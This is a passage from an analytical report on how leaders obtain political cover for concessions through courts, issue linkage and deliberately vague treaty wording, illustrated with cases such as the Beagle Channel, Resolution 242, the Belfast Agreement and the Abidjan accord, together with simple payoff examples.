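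## Do court rulings and international bodies give leaders cover for yielding?

Judges and arbitrators, unlike mediators, issue decisions that bind both sides, so a leader who loses land in court can tell the public that the government had to obey. Obeying also shows that the country keeps its legal promises, which makes it a safer partner for future treaties. The opponent learns little about the loser's resolve, because judges look at old treaties, maps and who has governed the land, not at how long each side would hold out in a fight. A firm government that believes in its case may also go to court, so losing there doesn't prove that it was afraid.

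Suppose the two parties in the opening example can go to court. Each expects 35 points from a fight and loses 20 by visibly retreating in talks. In court, each has an even chance of winning the whole 100-point prize, and losing there damages its reputation by only 5 points. Each therefore expects 50 − 2.5 = 47.5 points from the case, compared with 35 from a fight and 30 from an even split in public talks, so both should go to court.

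After the ruling, the loser gets nothing and is 5 points down, while a fight would still bring it 35 on average. It will therefore obey only if the penalty for defying the court is at least 40 points. If the court had divided the prize 60–40, the side with less would have 40 − 5 = 35, and even a slight penalty would be enough. A ruling is therefore hardest to obey when one side gets everything, as can easily happen in a dispute over who owns an island.

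### Which leaders go to court

Allee and Huth (2006), in *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement*, argue that leaders who expect to suffer at home for a voluntary concession will prefer to have a court or arbitrator order it. They tested this on nearly 1,500 rounds of talks over disputed territory. Leaders were more likely to choose legal settlement over bilateral talks when they had to answer more to the political opposition or when the dispute mattered more to the public. Simmons (2002), in *Capacity, Commitment, and Compliance*, similarly reports that governments that were politically unable to negotiate concessions were more likely to commit to arbitration.

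Like Beardsley's work on mediation, these results show when leaders seek cover, but not whether they get it. Going to court is also fairly unusual. In a companion article, Allee and Huth (2006) count dozens of territorial disputes that governments resolved through arbitration or courts in the twentieth century.

Leaders who answer to voters may also go to court to look tough, rather than to get cover for yielding. Christina Davis studied disputes at the World Trade Organization (WTO), where democracies bring the most cases and are also the most frequent defendants. She argues that a public lawsuit lets a government signal resolve and so get a better bargain. On this view, the need to cover a retreat does not explain the link between domestic pressure and litigation.

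Davis's explanation fits a government that files a complaint better than one that agrees to let judges decide who owns part of its territory. But even in trade, rulings seem to provide some cover. WTO judges sometimes rule against a policy while endorsing part of what the government was trying to do. Such endorsements make governments more likely to comply, and to comply sooner, when the legislature has to change the law, but make no visible difference when the executive can act alone. We would expect this if leaders use the ruling to persuade other people and don't need persuading themselves.

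### The Beagle Channel

Argentina and Chile disputed three small islands, Picton, Nueva and Lennox, at the eastern mouth of the Beagle Channel near the tip of South America. They agreed to arbitration in July 1971. Britain was formally the arbitrator, but according to *Beagle Channel Dispute*, the crown could only accept or reject the recommendation of a panel of international jurists. The panel gave all three islands to Chile, and Britain announced the award on 2 May 1977.

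By then a military junta ruled Argentina. It had a better excuse for yielding than most governments get, since foreign jurists had made the decision and a previous president had agreed to let them decide. But in January 1978 the junta declared the award "irremediably null", as quoted in Agenzia Fides' *40 years after the Beagle conflict* (2024).

Direct talks failed during 1978. Chile wanted to go to the International Court of Justice, while Argentina wanted to keep negotiating. On 9 December Argentina sent a naval squadron to the area, and Chile did the same. Two days later Pope John Paul II wrote to both presidents, urging a peaceful solution. Argentina's junta began an operation to seize the islands on 22 December. According to MIT's *Cascon Case CAR*, it accepted the Pope's mediation the same day, one day after Chile did. In January 1979 both governments signed a pledge in Montevideo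 to settle the dispute peacefully and return their forces to their early 1977 positions.

Cardinal Antonio Samoré led the mediation. After 19 months of inconclusive talks, the Pope put forward his own proposal. The Vatican did not publish it, but Keesing's (1981) reported that the islands would be Chilean and the area around them would become a jointly controlled zone of peace without military installations. Chile accepted in January 1981. Its dictator, Augusto Pinochet, said that the terms were not entirely satisfactory but that he had accepted them because of the Pope's "spiritual quality and moral force". Even though Chile would get the islands, Pinochet used the Pope to explain why he was settling for less than the award had given him.

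The junta replied in March with serious objections. Relations then worsened, according to Laudy's chronology of the mediation. In April Argentina arrested several Chilean officials, Chile retaliated in kind, and Argentina closed the border. In January 1982 Argentina announced that it was ending a 1972 treaty under which the two countries had agreed to settle disputes in court. That April a participant in the talks told the US Embassy in Rome (1982) that he saw no chance of significant progress by August, when he expected Chile to go to the World Court and the mediation to fail.

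By then Argentina had invaded the Falkland Islands, and in June it lost the war. The junta never recovered its standing. An elected president, Raúl Alfonsín, took office on 10 December 1983, and about six weeks later Argentina and Chile signed a declaration of peace and friendship. Alfonsín put the proposed settlement to a nonbinding referendum on 25 November 1984. About 70 percent of registered voters took part, and 83 percent of the valid votes were in favor. Four days later the two governments signed the treaty at the Vatican. Time reported that the treaty recognized Chilean sovereignty over the three islands. It came into force on 2 May 1985, eight years after Britain announced the award.

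### Why did Argentina accept from the Pope what it had refused from the judges?

The Pope had some advantages over the arbitrators as a source of cover. Most Argentines were Catholic, and a general who accepted the Pope's advice could present himself as loyal to the Church. Britain was a poor choice of arbitrator because Argentina claimed the Falklands, even though the jurists, not the British government, had decided the case. The award also gave Argentina none of the islands, while the mediation dealt with the surrounding sea as well, where Chile could give something back. In the numerical example, this is the difference between a ruling that leaves the loser with nothing and one that leaves it with 40.

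But the Pope had all of these advantages in 1981, when Argentina's junta turned down his proposal, as it had earlier rejected the binding award. By the time the junta fell, the award was no longer an option, but the mediation was still going and gave the new president something to sign. It may have helped that the proposal was nonbinding, because Argentina could object to it without formally breaking its word, and the talks could continue. Accepting the award after declaring it void would have been very awkward for Argentina.

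The change of government therefore probably explains more than the Pope's authority does. According to MIT's account, tension did not ease significantly until Alfonsín took office. He had not rejected the award or sent the fleet south, so he had no personal stand to back down from. His voters had also just seen how much harm a war over islands could do.

Argentina's position appears to have begun shifting earlier. In July 1983, with the military still in power, the jurists Santiago Benadava of Chile and Julio Barberis of Argentina held discussions and drafted an informal paper. This suggests that the defeat in the Falklands was itself a cause, since it made another war look like a worse option to anyone governing Argentina. The defeat also brought down the junta, so we can't tell from one case how much the defeat and the change of government each mattered.

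The Pope's clearest success came in December 1978, when he gave two governments that were preparing for war a way to stop without either yielding to the other. The junta could call off its invasion out of respect for the Pope, without giving up any territory. It is harder to give leaders cover for a loss than for a pause, and for the loss itself Alfonsín also used a referendum. When opponents accused him of giving away the islands, he could point to the more than ten million voters who had agreed to it.

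### What the public will accept

Survey experiments can test the effect of an excuse more cleanly, because researchers change only the reason a leader gives for backing down. In a 2015 survey reported in *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2017) presented people in China with a hypothetical conflict with Japan. Some respondents learned only that their leader had made concessions. Others also read one of five justifications: that China would use economic sanctions instead of force, that it was a peaceful nation, that conflict would hurt its development, that it had accepted UN mediation, or that the United States had made military threats.

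The first four reasons all raised approval of the leader above the level for conceding without a reason. The American threats lowered it, especially among nationalists and hawks. In both the UN and American cases, an outsider got China to back down, but respondents seem to have seen accepting the UN's mediation as a choice and yielding to a rival's threats as a defeat.

The UN may have started with an advantage. In March 2013, about six months after violent protests over islands that both China and Japan claim, researchers interviewed more than 1,400 people in five Chinese cities. Most thought the UN was the proper place to settle the dispute, according to the University of Western Australia's *Chinese public has no appetite for Senkakus fight*.

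Nguyen Cao, in *To war or not to war*, ran a similar test in Japan in December 2021, with a harsher scenario. His 1,905 respondents read that China had occupied part of the same islands, and that Japan's government had first taken a tough line and then backed down. These were the results:

| Reason the government gave | Change in approval |
|---|---|
| None | 21 percent approved |
| It would take China to an international court | +21 points |
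| Retaking the territory would cost many lives | +17 points |
| China was threatening war | +15 points |
| It was asking the UN to mediate | +14 points |
| China was threatening economic sanctions | +1 point (not significant) |

The court was the best excuse, but even then only about 42 percent of respondents approved of the government. It also differs somewhat from the excuse Allee and Huth had in mind, because respondents did not have to accept a ruling against Japan. Japan was suing China, which is a way of hitting back, and respondents may have expected Japan to win.

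A 2017 experiment asked 494 Indians to imagine that India would hand over two of three disputed islands to China or Pakistan. Some read that the government had decided this itself, and others that it was obeying an international court. After controlling for other differences between respondents, the court's involvement roughly tripled the odds of a more favorable view of the concession when the rival was China, and multiplied them by about 2.6 when it was Pakistan. It also made respondents more likely to see a compromise as fair, but it didn't make them less worried that the rival would feel emboldened and demand more land.

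### Cover at home and reputation abroad

If a ruling hid a government's weakness, it should reassure foreign observers as well as voters. The evidence on other excuses is discouraging. The University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page summarizes experiments that Shoko Kohama, Kai Quek and Atsushi Tago ran in Japan on the dispute with China. Strategies that reduced the political damage to a leader at home also made the leader's own public think the country's reputation had suffered less, but they generally did not have that effect on people on the other side.

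The reputational penalty, r, therefore has two parts, one domestic and one among rivals, and these excuses mostly reduce the domestic part. In the opening example, each side's penalty was 20 points. If 12 of those are domestic and an excuse halves them, each penalty falls to 14. The total of 28 is less than the combined fighting costs of 30, so a deal is possible. If only 6 are domestic, each penalty falls to 17, the total is 34, and the deadlock remains. These excuses should therefore help most when a leader mainly fears losing the next election, and least when the main fear is looking weak to the next rival.

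A court ruling might persuade foreign observers better than these excuses do, because it gives them a real alternative explanation for the retreat, but none of these experiments tested that.

### When the cover fails

Courts may get credit for concessions that leaders had already decided to make. A government that can't bear to lose disputed land will stay out of court, so we can learn little from a good record of compliance about whether judges can make an unwilling government obey. This weakens claims about the power of courts more than it weakens the argument about cover, because a ruling is supposed to help leaders who are willing to yield but afraid to do it openly.

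It is also not enough for a leader who agrees to arbitration to expect to comply, because someone else may be in power when the award arrives. Argentina's president in 1971 could judge whether he would obey an award, but not whether the officers in power six years later would. A quicker procedure would reduce this risk.

Courts can also stop providing cover if leaders turn to them whenever they want to give something up, because observers will learn to treat the lawsuit itself as the concession. Losing cases may also turn the public against the law. Chung, a political scientist at Columbia University, found in an experiment that Chinese citizens who learned that other countries had sued China at the WTO became less supportive of international law, especially when the United States had sued. A leader would then have the least cover in disputes with the country's main rival, where backing down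 is already hardest. But the experiment measured reactions to being sued and did not follow people through a series of defeats.

Governments can weaken this cover by attacking a court whose help they may need later. After Argentina declared the 1977 award void, it could hardly tell its public that international judges should be obeyed, and in 1982 it withdrew from the treaty that would have let Chile take the case to court again. When a later Argentine government wanted to settle, it relied on the Pope and its own voters for cover.

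## Can adding issues let both sides claim a gain?

The Pope's mediation between Argentina and Chile covered the sea as well as the islands. It used issue linkage, in which the parties settle several disputes in one package and each side gives way on some and gains on others.

Suppose a fishing country and a farming country dispute a bay and a valley. The fishing country values the bay at 60 points and the valley at 20, while the farming country values the bay at 20 and the valley at 60. If they split both places evenly, each country gets half of 60 plus half of 20, or 40 points. If the fishing country takes the whole bay and the farming country takes the whole valley, each gets 60, and each government can tell its public that it won.

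The extra 20 points can break a deadlock over reputation even if conceding does as much damage as before. Suppose the countries are equally strong, a war would decide who gets both places, and both governments have publicly demanded everything. As in the report's first example, each side loses 15 points by fighting and 20 by retreating from its demand. Each then expects 40 − 15 = 25 points from a war but only 40 − 20 = 20 from an even split, so they fight. The trade gives each 60 − 20 = 40 points, so they settle. The trade works as long as neither side's penalty for retreating is above 35 points, compared with 15 for an even split.

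The economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett published a theory of mutually beneficial linkages in 1979. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, showed that adding an issue can create or widen the range of possible agreements, but can also benefit one side at the other's expense or destroy an otherwise possible deal. As an example of a destroyed deal, suppose the two countries add a disputed shrine that each values at 50 points. Each government would lose a further 40 points of reputation if it accepted less than the whole shrine. If they trade the bay for the valley and share the shrine, each gets 85 points and loses 60, which leaves 25. Fighting for all three places would leave each side with 50 points if war still took away 15, so adding the shrine causes a war.

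### What observers learn from a package

Like a mediator's proposal, a trade can also reduce the reputational penalty itself by making the reason for a concession harder to see. Observers may not know whether the farming country gave up the bay because it was afraid or because it wanted the valley.

Suppose fighting is worth 25 points to a weak country and 35 to a firm one, because the weak country would lose more in a war. Leaving reputation aside, only a weak country would accept a settlement worth 30, so accepting it reveals weakness. Both kinds would accept a trade worth 60, so a rival can't tell from the trade which kind of country made it.

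This works only if observers can see what each side gained and believe that side wanted it. If rivals think the valley is worthless, they will see it as an excuse for surrendering the bay. Khrushchev got little of this benefit in 1962 because half of the Cuban settlement was secret.

### Does offering a trade look weak?

The political scientist James Morrow argued in 1992 that offering to link issues can be risky in a crisis, because the opponent may take the offer as a sign of weakness as well as of willingness to compromise. Governments may then avoid linkages that both would like.

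For example, suppose the fishing country offers the valley in return for the bay. The farming country can accept and get 60 points, or demand the valley and half the bay, which would be worth 70. A weak fishing country would give in and keep half the bay, worth 30 points to it. A firm one would fight, and the farming country would expect 25 points from the war. If the farming country thinks its opponent is equally likely to be weak or firm, the bigger demand brings it only 47.5 points on average, so it accepts the trade. But if weak countries make such offers four times as often as firm ones, then after seeing the offer, the farming country should think its opponent is 80 percent likely to be weak. The bigger demand then brings 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 25 = 61 points on average, slightly more than the 60 from the trade.

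Firm countries that expect this response will stop offering trades, which makes any remaining offers an even clearer sign of weakness. Trager (2010), in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, accepts that such beliefs can block agreement but points out that they can persist even if they are false. If everyone thinks only weak states offer compromises, nobody offers one, so nobody finds out whether the belief is right. Settlement becomes easier when each side believes the other does not always see compromise as weakness.

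In a related model, from *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (Trager, 2024), states find it worthwhile to make compromise offers even though doing so leads an adversary to think they would concede more. An intermediary, perhaps an AI system, could also get around Morrow's problem by learning privately what each side values and proposing the trade itself, so that neither side has to go first.

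### How giving up one issue makes another demand believable

In Vienna in 1961, Kennedy told Khrushchev, "We are not now talking about Laos." The two governments were still negotiating over Laos, but Kennedy wanted to convince Khrushchev that the United States would not give way over Berlin. Trager argues that admitting flexibility on one issue can make a state's firmness on another more credible, even if making the statement requires no sacrifice.

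In his worked example, a state threatens war over two issues, and only that state knows which of them it would fight for. Getting its way on both is worth 50 to it, and war is worth 20. Losing an issue lowers its payoff by 35 if the issue is important to it and by 5 if not, so it would rather fight than lose an important issue. The target also values getting its way on both at 50 and war at 20, but losing an important issue lowers its payoff by only 15. Each side thinks there is a 60 percent chance that any given issue is important to the other.

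Suppose that only Berlin is important to the threatening state. If it says so, the target believes it and concedes Berlin but not Laos, which leaves the threatening state with 50 − 5 = 45. If it pretends that both are important, the target gives up both 64 percent of the time and otherwise gives up neither, which leads to war. Exaggerating therefore brings

0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 20 = 39.2.

The threatening state does better by telling the truth, because exaggerating would risk a war over Berlin for the sake of Laos, which it hardly cares about. The target can therefore be certain that the state will fight for Berlin, whereas before it put the chance at 60 percent.

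A demand for both issues is less reliable, since states that wouldn't fight for either also make it. It still raises the target's estimate of the chance that the state will fight unless it gets both, from 36 to 69 percent. Trager's historical example is from the Middle East war of October 1973, when the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, proposed that the two superpowers send troops to the region together and warned that the Soviet Union might otherwise act alone. The United States rejected both possibilities, passing up a compromise it could have had, and the Soviet Union backed down. Trager thinks it did so partly because of the American refusal and partly because Egypt feared a superpower conflict on its soil.

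These signals work best when the target seems likely to stand firm. In the worked example, if the chance of winning both issues rose above five in six, a state that cared only about Berlin would do better by demanding Laos too, so the target could no longer trust the state's demands to show what it cared about. In another of Trager's examples, the chance of war jumps from below 40 percent to above 60 percent when the target becomes so likely to yield on one issue that the threatening state's demands reveal less.

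Trager's model ends with the crisis, so it leaves out the later rivals who matter most to a reputation for resolve. It also assumes that the importance of one issue is independent of the importance of the other. Trager acknowledges that when two issues are very similar, giving way on one may suggest that a state would give way on the other too. A government that gives up one disputed island to keep another may therefore invite more doubt about its resolve than one that gives up a bay to keep a valley.

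### Trade offers in alliance talks

*Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) examines European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945. Existing data covered signed treaties but not failed talks, so Poast searched diplomatic histories for the failures. He compared talks that included an offer of trade cooperation with similar talks that did not. His dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, reports that such an offer raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points. Historians may have overlooked some offers in the talks that failed, which would make linkage look more effective than it was. When Poast allowed for this, the largest possible effect fell to 23 points.

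An article of the same title by Poast (2013) covers earlier talks, from 1815 to 1859, and finds no benefit. Trade offers appeared to lower the chance of agreement by 51 percentage points, though the sample was very small. Adding an issue helps only if the other side wants what is offered, and most European governments did not yet see freer trade as a benefit. In 1816, for example, Spain wanted British help against rebellions in its colonies, but Britain would help only if Spain opened the colonies to trade, and Spain refused.

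Of the 308 negotiations that Poast collected for the whole period, only 20 included an offer of trade or aid. He notes that this rarity is consistent with Morrow's argument. It also means these large effects come from a handful of cases. The governments in these talks were considering an alliance, so they had less reason to worry about looking weak to each other than two rivals in a crisis would.

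### Farmers, exporters and package deals

Agricultural trade provides better evidence on the domestic part of the reputational penalty, because a government that opens its markets to foreign food has to answer to its own farmers. In *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions*, Davis (2001) studied 267 cases between 1970 and 1999 in which the United States asked Japan or the European Union to reduce barriers to farm products, with each product counted as a separate case. She graded how tightly the talks linked agriculture to industry, from talks about farm goods alone to packages that governments had to accept or reject as a whole. Moving from the loosest linkage to the tightest raised the predicted chance of major liberalization by 70 percentage points for Japan and 41 for the European Union.

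Davis (2004) attributes this to a change in who lobbies the government. When the deal covers only food, farmers protest and few others care. Exporters start to push for an agreement when they can gain foreign markets only if farmers give way. Case studies of the negotiations in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* support this explanation.

Japan behaved this way in the Uruguay Round, the world trade talks of 1986 to 1994. In 1991 the head of the world trade body proposed a single agreement covering every sector. Japan's export association endorsed it at once and urged the government to be more flexible on agriculture. Two years later Japan ended its ban on importing rice. In 1998, by contrast, talks among Pacific countries let each government choose which sectors to open. Japanese businesses stayed largely silent, and Japan refused even a small concession on fish.

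Davis compared linkage with American threats. When the United States made a specific threat, the predicted chance of major liberalization was 15 percent if Japan's ruling party held 40 percent of lower house seats, but 74 percent if it held 60 percent. A weak government apparently could not risk being seen to yield to foreign pressure. The effect of linkage did not depend on the party's strength in this way, as we would expect if a package deal gives a government an answer to the charge that it gave in.

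The figures probably overstate the effect of linkage alone. Many of the most tightly linked cases come from a single negotiation, the Uruguay Round, which appears as dozens of cases because each product is counted separately. Some other feature of that round may explain part of the difference.

### New opponents and failed packages

Each issue in a package has its own losers. In the opening example, the farming country gains overall, but its fishermen lose the whole bay, whereas an even split would have left them half. This gives them a reason to oppose the treaty, even though most of it concerns other issues. Governments may have to compensate such groups, as Japan did with a six-billion-dollar program for rural areas when it ratified the Uruguay Round's agreement on agriculture. Such compensation reduces what the country gains from the deal.

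A package can also fail because of its most difficult part. If five issues each have a 90 percent chance of being settled, and success on one doesn't affect the others, the chance of settling all five is 59 percent. At a December 1990 meeting in Brussels, the Latin American countries refused to negotiate on anything until the United States, Europe and Japan agreed to substantial agricultural reforms. The meeting ended without a deal on any subject, and the round took over three more years to finish.

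Negotiators can reduce this risk by letting governments accept some parts of a deal and reject others, but this removes the pressure that makes linkage work. In the Tokyo Round of the 1970s, governments could choose among ten separate agreements. Schoppa writes in *Agricultural Trade* that the round greatly reduced tariffs on manufactured goods but treated agriculture as a side issue. Europe refused to change its farm policy, and Japan kept many of its quotas.

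Linkage also affects whether the parties keep an agreement after they sign it. *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* argues that when issues are separable, a single large agreement can make cooperation easier to enforce. If the fishing country values its access to the bay far more than anything it could gain by cheating there, fear of losing the bay can also stop it from cheating in the valley. The paper finds the opposite when issues are complements, meaning roughly that cooperation on one makes cooperation on the other more valuable. Linked punishments can also spread a breakdown from one agreement to another. In the model in Lohmann's *Linkage Politics*, breaking an agreement at home can end cooperation abroad, and vice versa.

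### Paying for invented disputes

Rivals may also start disputes just to trade them away. Suppose the fishing country claims a lighthouse that it does not want but that the farming country values at 20 points. The farming country would be better off giving up anything it values at less than 20 points to end the claim. If the fishing country loses 5 points by making the claim, it gains from any concession worth more than that to it, and other neighbors can see that such claims work. The farming country then gets the reputation for giving in that it wanted to avoid, even though each trade looked sensible on its own.

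A government could refuse to offer anything in exchange for dropping claims first made after talks began, but a patient rival would make its claims earlier. It could also offer only things it values little, which would limit its losses but not discourage the next claim. The best protection may be to find out how much the rival cares, for example by letting a weak claim stand for a while and seeing whether the rival commits any resources to pursuing it. This takes time, which the parties may not have in a crisis.

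## Does deliberately vague wording settle a dispute or postpone it?

Two sides that can't agree on an issue, and have nothing to trade for it, may still agree on wording that each can read as consistent with its own position. This is called constructive ambiguity. Neither leader visibly retreats, so each suffers less damage to their reputation than an open concession would cause. Voters can also read what their government has signed, which they can't do with a secret deal. But a vague clause often means that neither side has yet made the concession that a secret deal would hide.

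### Withdrawal from "territories"

In the June 1967 war, Israel captured the Sinai Peninsula, the Gaza Strip, the West Bank and the Golan Heights. Arab governments wanted all the land back, and Israel refused to return to its prewar lines. That November the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 242, which called for Israeli forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Britain's ambassador, Lord Caradon, who sponsored the text, had refused Soviet requests to make it cover all the territories.

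The resolution's wording let each side defend its own reading at home without the other's agreement. Israel's government could tell its public that withdrawing from some of the land would be enough, since the English text has neither "the" nor "all" before "territories". It could also point to the phrase "secure and recognized boundaries", which implied that the old lines might change. Egypt and Jordan could tell their publics that Israel had to leave all of the land, citing the preamble, which rules out acquiring territory by war, and the French version, whose "des territoires" reads most naturally as "from the territories".

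The disagreement returned when the UN envoy, Gunnar Jarring, asked for specifics. In February 1971 he asked Israel to commit to leaving Egyptian territory and Egypt to commit to peace. Egypt said it would make peace on those terms. Israel replied that it would not withdraw to the lines of 4 June 1967, and Jarring's mission stalled. Egypt and Syria went to war with Israel two years later.

The resolution was still useful. Egypt and Israel named it as the basis of their 1979 peace treaty, under which Israel returned all of Sinai, so its vagueness did not prevent a precise agreement later. On the West Bank, the dispute over which reading is right remains unsettled after almost sixty years. Israel has controlled the land throughout and has built settlements there, so the delay has favored Israel's reading.

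### What postponement is worth

In the opening example, a fight is worth 35 points to each side but an open even split only 30, because conceding costs each 20 in reputation. Suppose a vague text stops the fighting and reduces each penalty to 5. If the two sides later fill the gap with an even split, each ends with 45 points. If they fail, they fight after all, and each loses a further 10 points because its leaders had said the matter was settled. Each then ends with 25. The vague text is worth signing if the sides have a better than even chance of filling the gap, because

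½ × 45 + ½ × 25 = 35.

A leader who expects to leave office before vague wording causes trouble will accept a higher risk of failure, since a successor will have to deal with it. Negotiators may therefore favor vague wording more than they should.

### Weapons in Northern Ireland

The Belfast Agreement of April 1998 set up a government in Northern Ireland to be shared by unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. The most difficult issue was the weapons of the Irish Republican Army (IRA). The parties confirmed their intention to "use any influence they may have" to get all paramilitary groups to disarm within two years of the referendums approving the agreement, "in the context of the implementation of the overall settlement".

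Sinn Féin, the party linked to the IRA, could say that it had promised only to use its influence, and that disarmament depended on other changes, such as police reform. David Trimble, who led the largest unionist party, could point to the two-year target. He also had a letter from the British prime minister, Tony Blair, saying that disarmament should begin straight away. The letter was not part of the agreement, and Sinn Féin had not accepted it.

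The agreement did not say whether Sinn Féin could join the government before the IRA disarmed. Unionists at first refused to govern with Sinn Féin before disarmament, so the new government did not take office until December 1999. Britain suspended it about ten weeks later because the IRA had still not given up any weapons. It returned in May 2000, after the IRA promised to put its arms beyond use and to let two foreign inspectors see some of them. Trimble resigned in July 2001 over the lack of progress, and the IRA first put weapons beyond use that October. A year later Britain suspended the government again over allegations of IRA spying, and it did not return until May 2007.

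Disarmament also raised the problem of saving face. In October 2003 the IRA put more weapons beyond use but insisted on keeping the details confidential. The independent commission that verified the process could not describe what it had seen, which left Trimble with too little to show his voters. He halted planned steps towards restoring the government, and the following month his party lost its lead to Ian Paisley's harder-line unionists. Paisley demanded photographs and said that the IRA should wear "sackcloth and ashes". The IRA refused to be humiliated, and a near-complete deal collapsed in December 2004. In September 2005 the commission announced that the IRA had disarmed, with a Catholic priest and a Protestant minister as witnesses but no published photographs.

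### Could the parties have signed something clearer?

Britain had already tried a clear demand, insisting in March 1995 that the IRA begin to disarm before Sinn Féin could join the talks. The IRA did not, and in February 1996 it ended its ceasefire by bombing London's Docklands, killing two people. Sinn Féin joined the talks in 1997, after Britain dropped the condition and the IRA declared a new ceasefire.

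If the text had stated openly that Sinn Féin could govern while the IRA kept its weapons, it would probably have lost Trimble's support. One of his negotiators, Jeffrey Donaldson, walked out on the last day because the agreement did not make disarmament a condition of joining the government. Many more unionists would likely have followed him if the wording had been explicit.

So the parties probably could not have signed a precise answer to the main question in 1998. They might have agreed on what would happen if the two years passed without disarmament, or on who would decide whether a party had done enough. Even that would have been hard, since any default rule would have favored one side. But without one, Trimble could do little except resign or press Britain to suspend the government.

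The vagueness did harm, but the likely alternative in April 1998 was no agreement. The IRA largely kept its ceasefire during the years of crisis and disarmed more than five years after the target date. We can't tell how much of this the agreement caused, because many of the IRA's leaders were already moving towards politics.

### Water without a source

In their 1994 peace treaty, Israel and Jordan agreed to "cooperate in finding sources" to supply Jordan with an extra 50 million cubic metres of drinking water a year, but they did not specify where the water would come from or who would pay for it. Jordan's government could therefore announce the 50 million as a gain, while Israel's could say it had not promised to give up that much of its own water.

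A joint committee had one year to produce a plan, but the two governments still had to approve it. They quarreled over the clause until 1997, when Israel agreed to supply about half the amount as a temporary measure. The treaty also had no rule for sharing shortages. When a drought came in 1999, Israel proposed cutting its deliveries by more than half. Jordan protested, and Israel backed down.

In 2008, the geographer Itay Fischhendler argued that the treaty's ambiguity had helped protect the negotiators from opponents at home but had later contributed to conflict over carrying out the terms. These disputes were much less dangerous than those over the West Bank or the IRA's weapons. Both governments valued the peace more than the disputed water, so each had a reason to resolve their differences.

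### A ceasefire that each side read differently

In November 1996 the government of Sierra Leone and the rebel Revolutionary United Front (RUF) signed the Abidjan Peace Accord, but fighting resumed within months. For *Ambiguous Provisions of Peace Agreements*, Foday-Musa interviewed 40 people who had taken part in the peace process or knew it well, including former officials, rebels and mediators. More than 85 percent said key sections of the accord were vague.

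The government expected the RUF to disarm first, while the RUF expected political reforms to come first. The RUF also thought the accord gave all its fighters immunity from prosecution, whereas the government thought only those who disarmed qualified. A former monitor said that "there was no arbiter to resolve this". The commission in charge of carrying out the accord had no money and no power to punish violations, according to one of its former members. At least 78 percent of the interviewees thought monitoring either did not exist or did not work.

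Each side therefore took the other's interpretation as a sign of bad faith. People who had never wanted peace could also delay disarmament or keep militias active while claiming to comply, which Foday-Musa calls "compliance sabotage". A precise text would have reduced this sabotage, because delays are harder to explain away when the agreement sets a deadline.

The interviews took place 27 years after the accord, and people who know that an agreement failed can easily find faults in its wording. The text was clearer than the study suggests on one point. It named Executive Outcomes, a mercenary company working for the government, and required it to leave five weeks after neutral monitors arrived. The RUF's leader, Foday Sankoh, resisted the monitors' deployment, and they never came. Foday-Musa accepts that vagueness was not the only cause of the collapse, since Sankoh also wanted to keep his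 army and the resource-rich areas it held. A more precise accord might have exposed his intentions sooner without changing them.

### Do open-ended agreements fail more often?

Comparing many agreements should help to separate the wording from the people who sign it. Park (2023), in *Does flexibility promote the implementation of civil war cease-fire agreements?*, examined 50 ceasefires signed between 1989 and 2008. Park gave each one a score from zero to five, with a point for each of these features:

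- a clause allowing changes on a specific issue
- a clause allowing changes to the whole agreement
- a plan for further talks on details
- a plan for negotiations on new issues
- no statement that the agreement is binding

Each extra point was associated with a 46 percent higher risk of violation at any given time when time was counted from the day the ceasefire took effect. The risk was 32 percent higher when time was counted from the day of signing, but the statistical evidence for that increase was weaker.

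Park suggests that a side that expects to renegotiate has a reason to fight for a better position first. It may also see little point in carrying out terms that could soon change. A country can survive one violation of an ordinary trade agreement and respond later, but a rebel group that has given up its weapons may not be able to respond.

These clauses differ from vague wording. A ceasefire can specify exactly where each army must stand and still provide for further talks, and an agreement that provides for none can be very unclear. The finding is relevant to constructive ambiguity mainly because these clauses, like ambiguous wording, leave important matters for later.

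It also doesn't show that open-ended terms caused the violations. Enemies who distrust each other may be unable to agree on anything firmer, and their ceasefires would be fragile whatever the wording. Park allows for several differences between the conflicts, including whether the two sides signed during or after the fighting, but warns against treating the relationship as causal.

Any comparison of vague and precise agreements has the same problem, because negotiators tend to use vague wording in the hardest cases. In a hypothetical set of 100 disputes, half are easy and half are hard. The parties to the easy ones sign precise agreements, and 5 of the 50 fail. The parties to the hard ones can sign only vague agreements, and 25 of the 50 fail. Vague agreements then fail five times as often. But if 40 of the hard disputes would have ended in fighting without any agreement, the vague wording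 prevented 15 fights.

### The case for leaving gaps

Arnault (2006), in *Good Agreement?*, describes two schools of thought among people who work on peace processes. One treats the text as the foundation of the peace, so a mediator should insist on precise and workable terms even if the parties are impatient. The other treats the text as one stage in a long transition, where keeping up momentum matters more than getting the words right. On this view, the parties can clear up ambiguities and fill gaps later, and some issues that once seemed impossible to resolve will matter less as the parties learn to prefer accommodation.

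Northern Ireland gives this second view some support, since the weapons the IRA would not give up in 1998 were much less use to it by 2005. But the argument depends on trust growing, and a vague clause can destroy trust, as one seems to have done in Sierra Leone. Vague wording is most likely to work when the agreement immediately brings the parties benefits, such as trade or seats in government, that they would lose by fighting over what it left unclear.

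Arnault does not recommend leaving everything for later. If an agreement does not address a party's vital concerns, the UN should assume that "there is no settlement yet" and ask the parties to take further steps. It can also insist on an interim period before the timetable for carrying out the agreement begins. A vague text is more dangerous when outsiders treat it as a full settlement, withdraw their peacekeepers and stop pressing the parties to resolve what remains.

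### The memorandum between the United States and Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a major oil route, by targeting ships. Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire in April and mediated talks on a 14-point memorandum, which the American and Iranian presidents signed on 17 June. The memorandum declared a permanent end to military operations and gave the two governments 60 days, extendable if both agreed, to negotiate a final nuclear deal. These details come from the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026).

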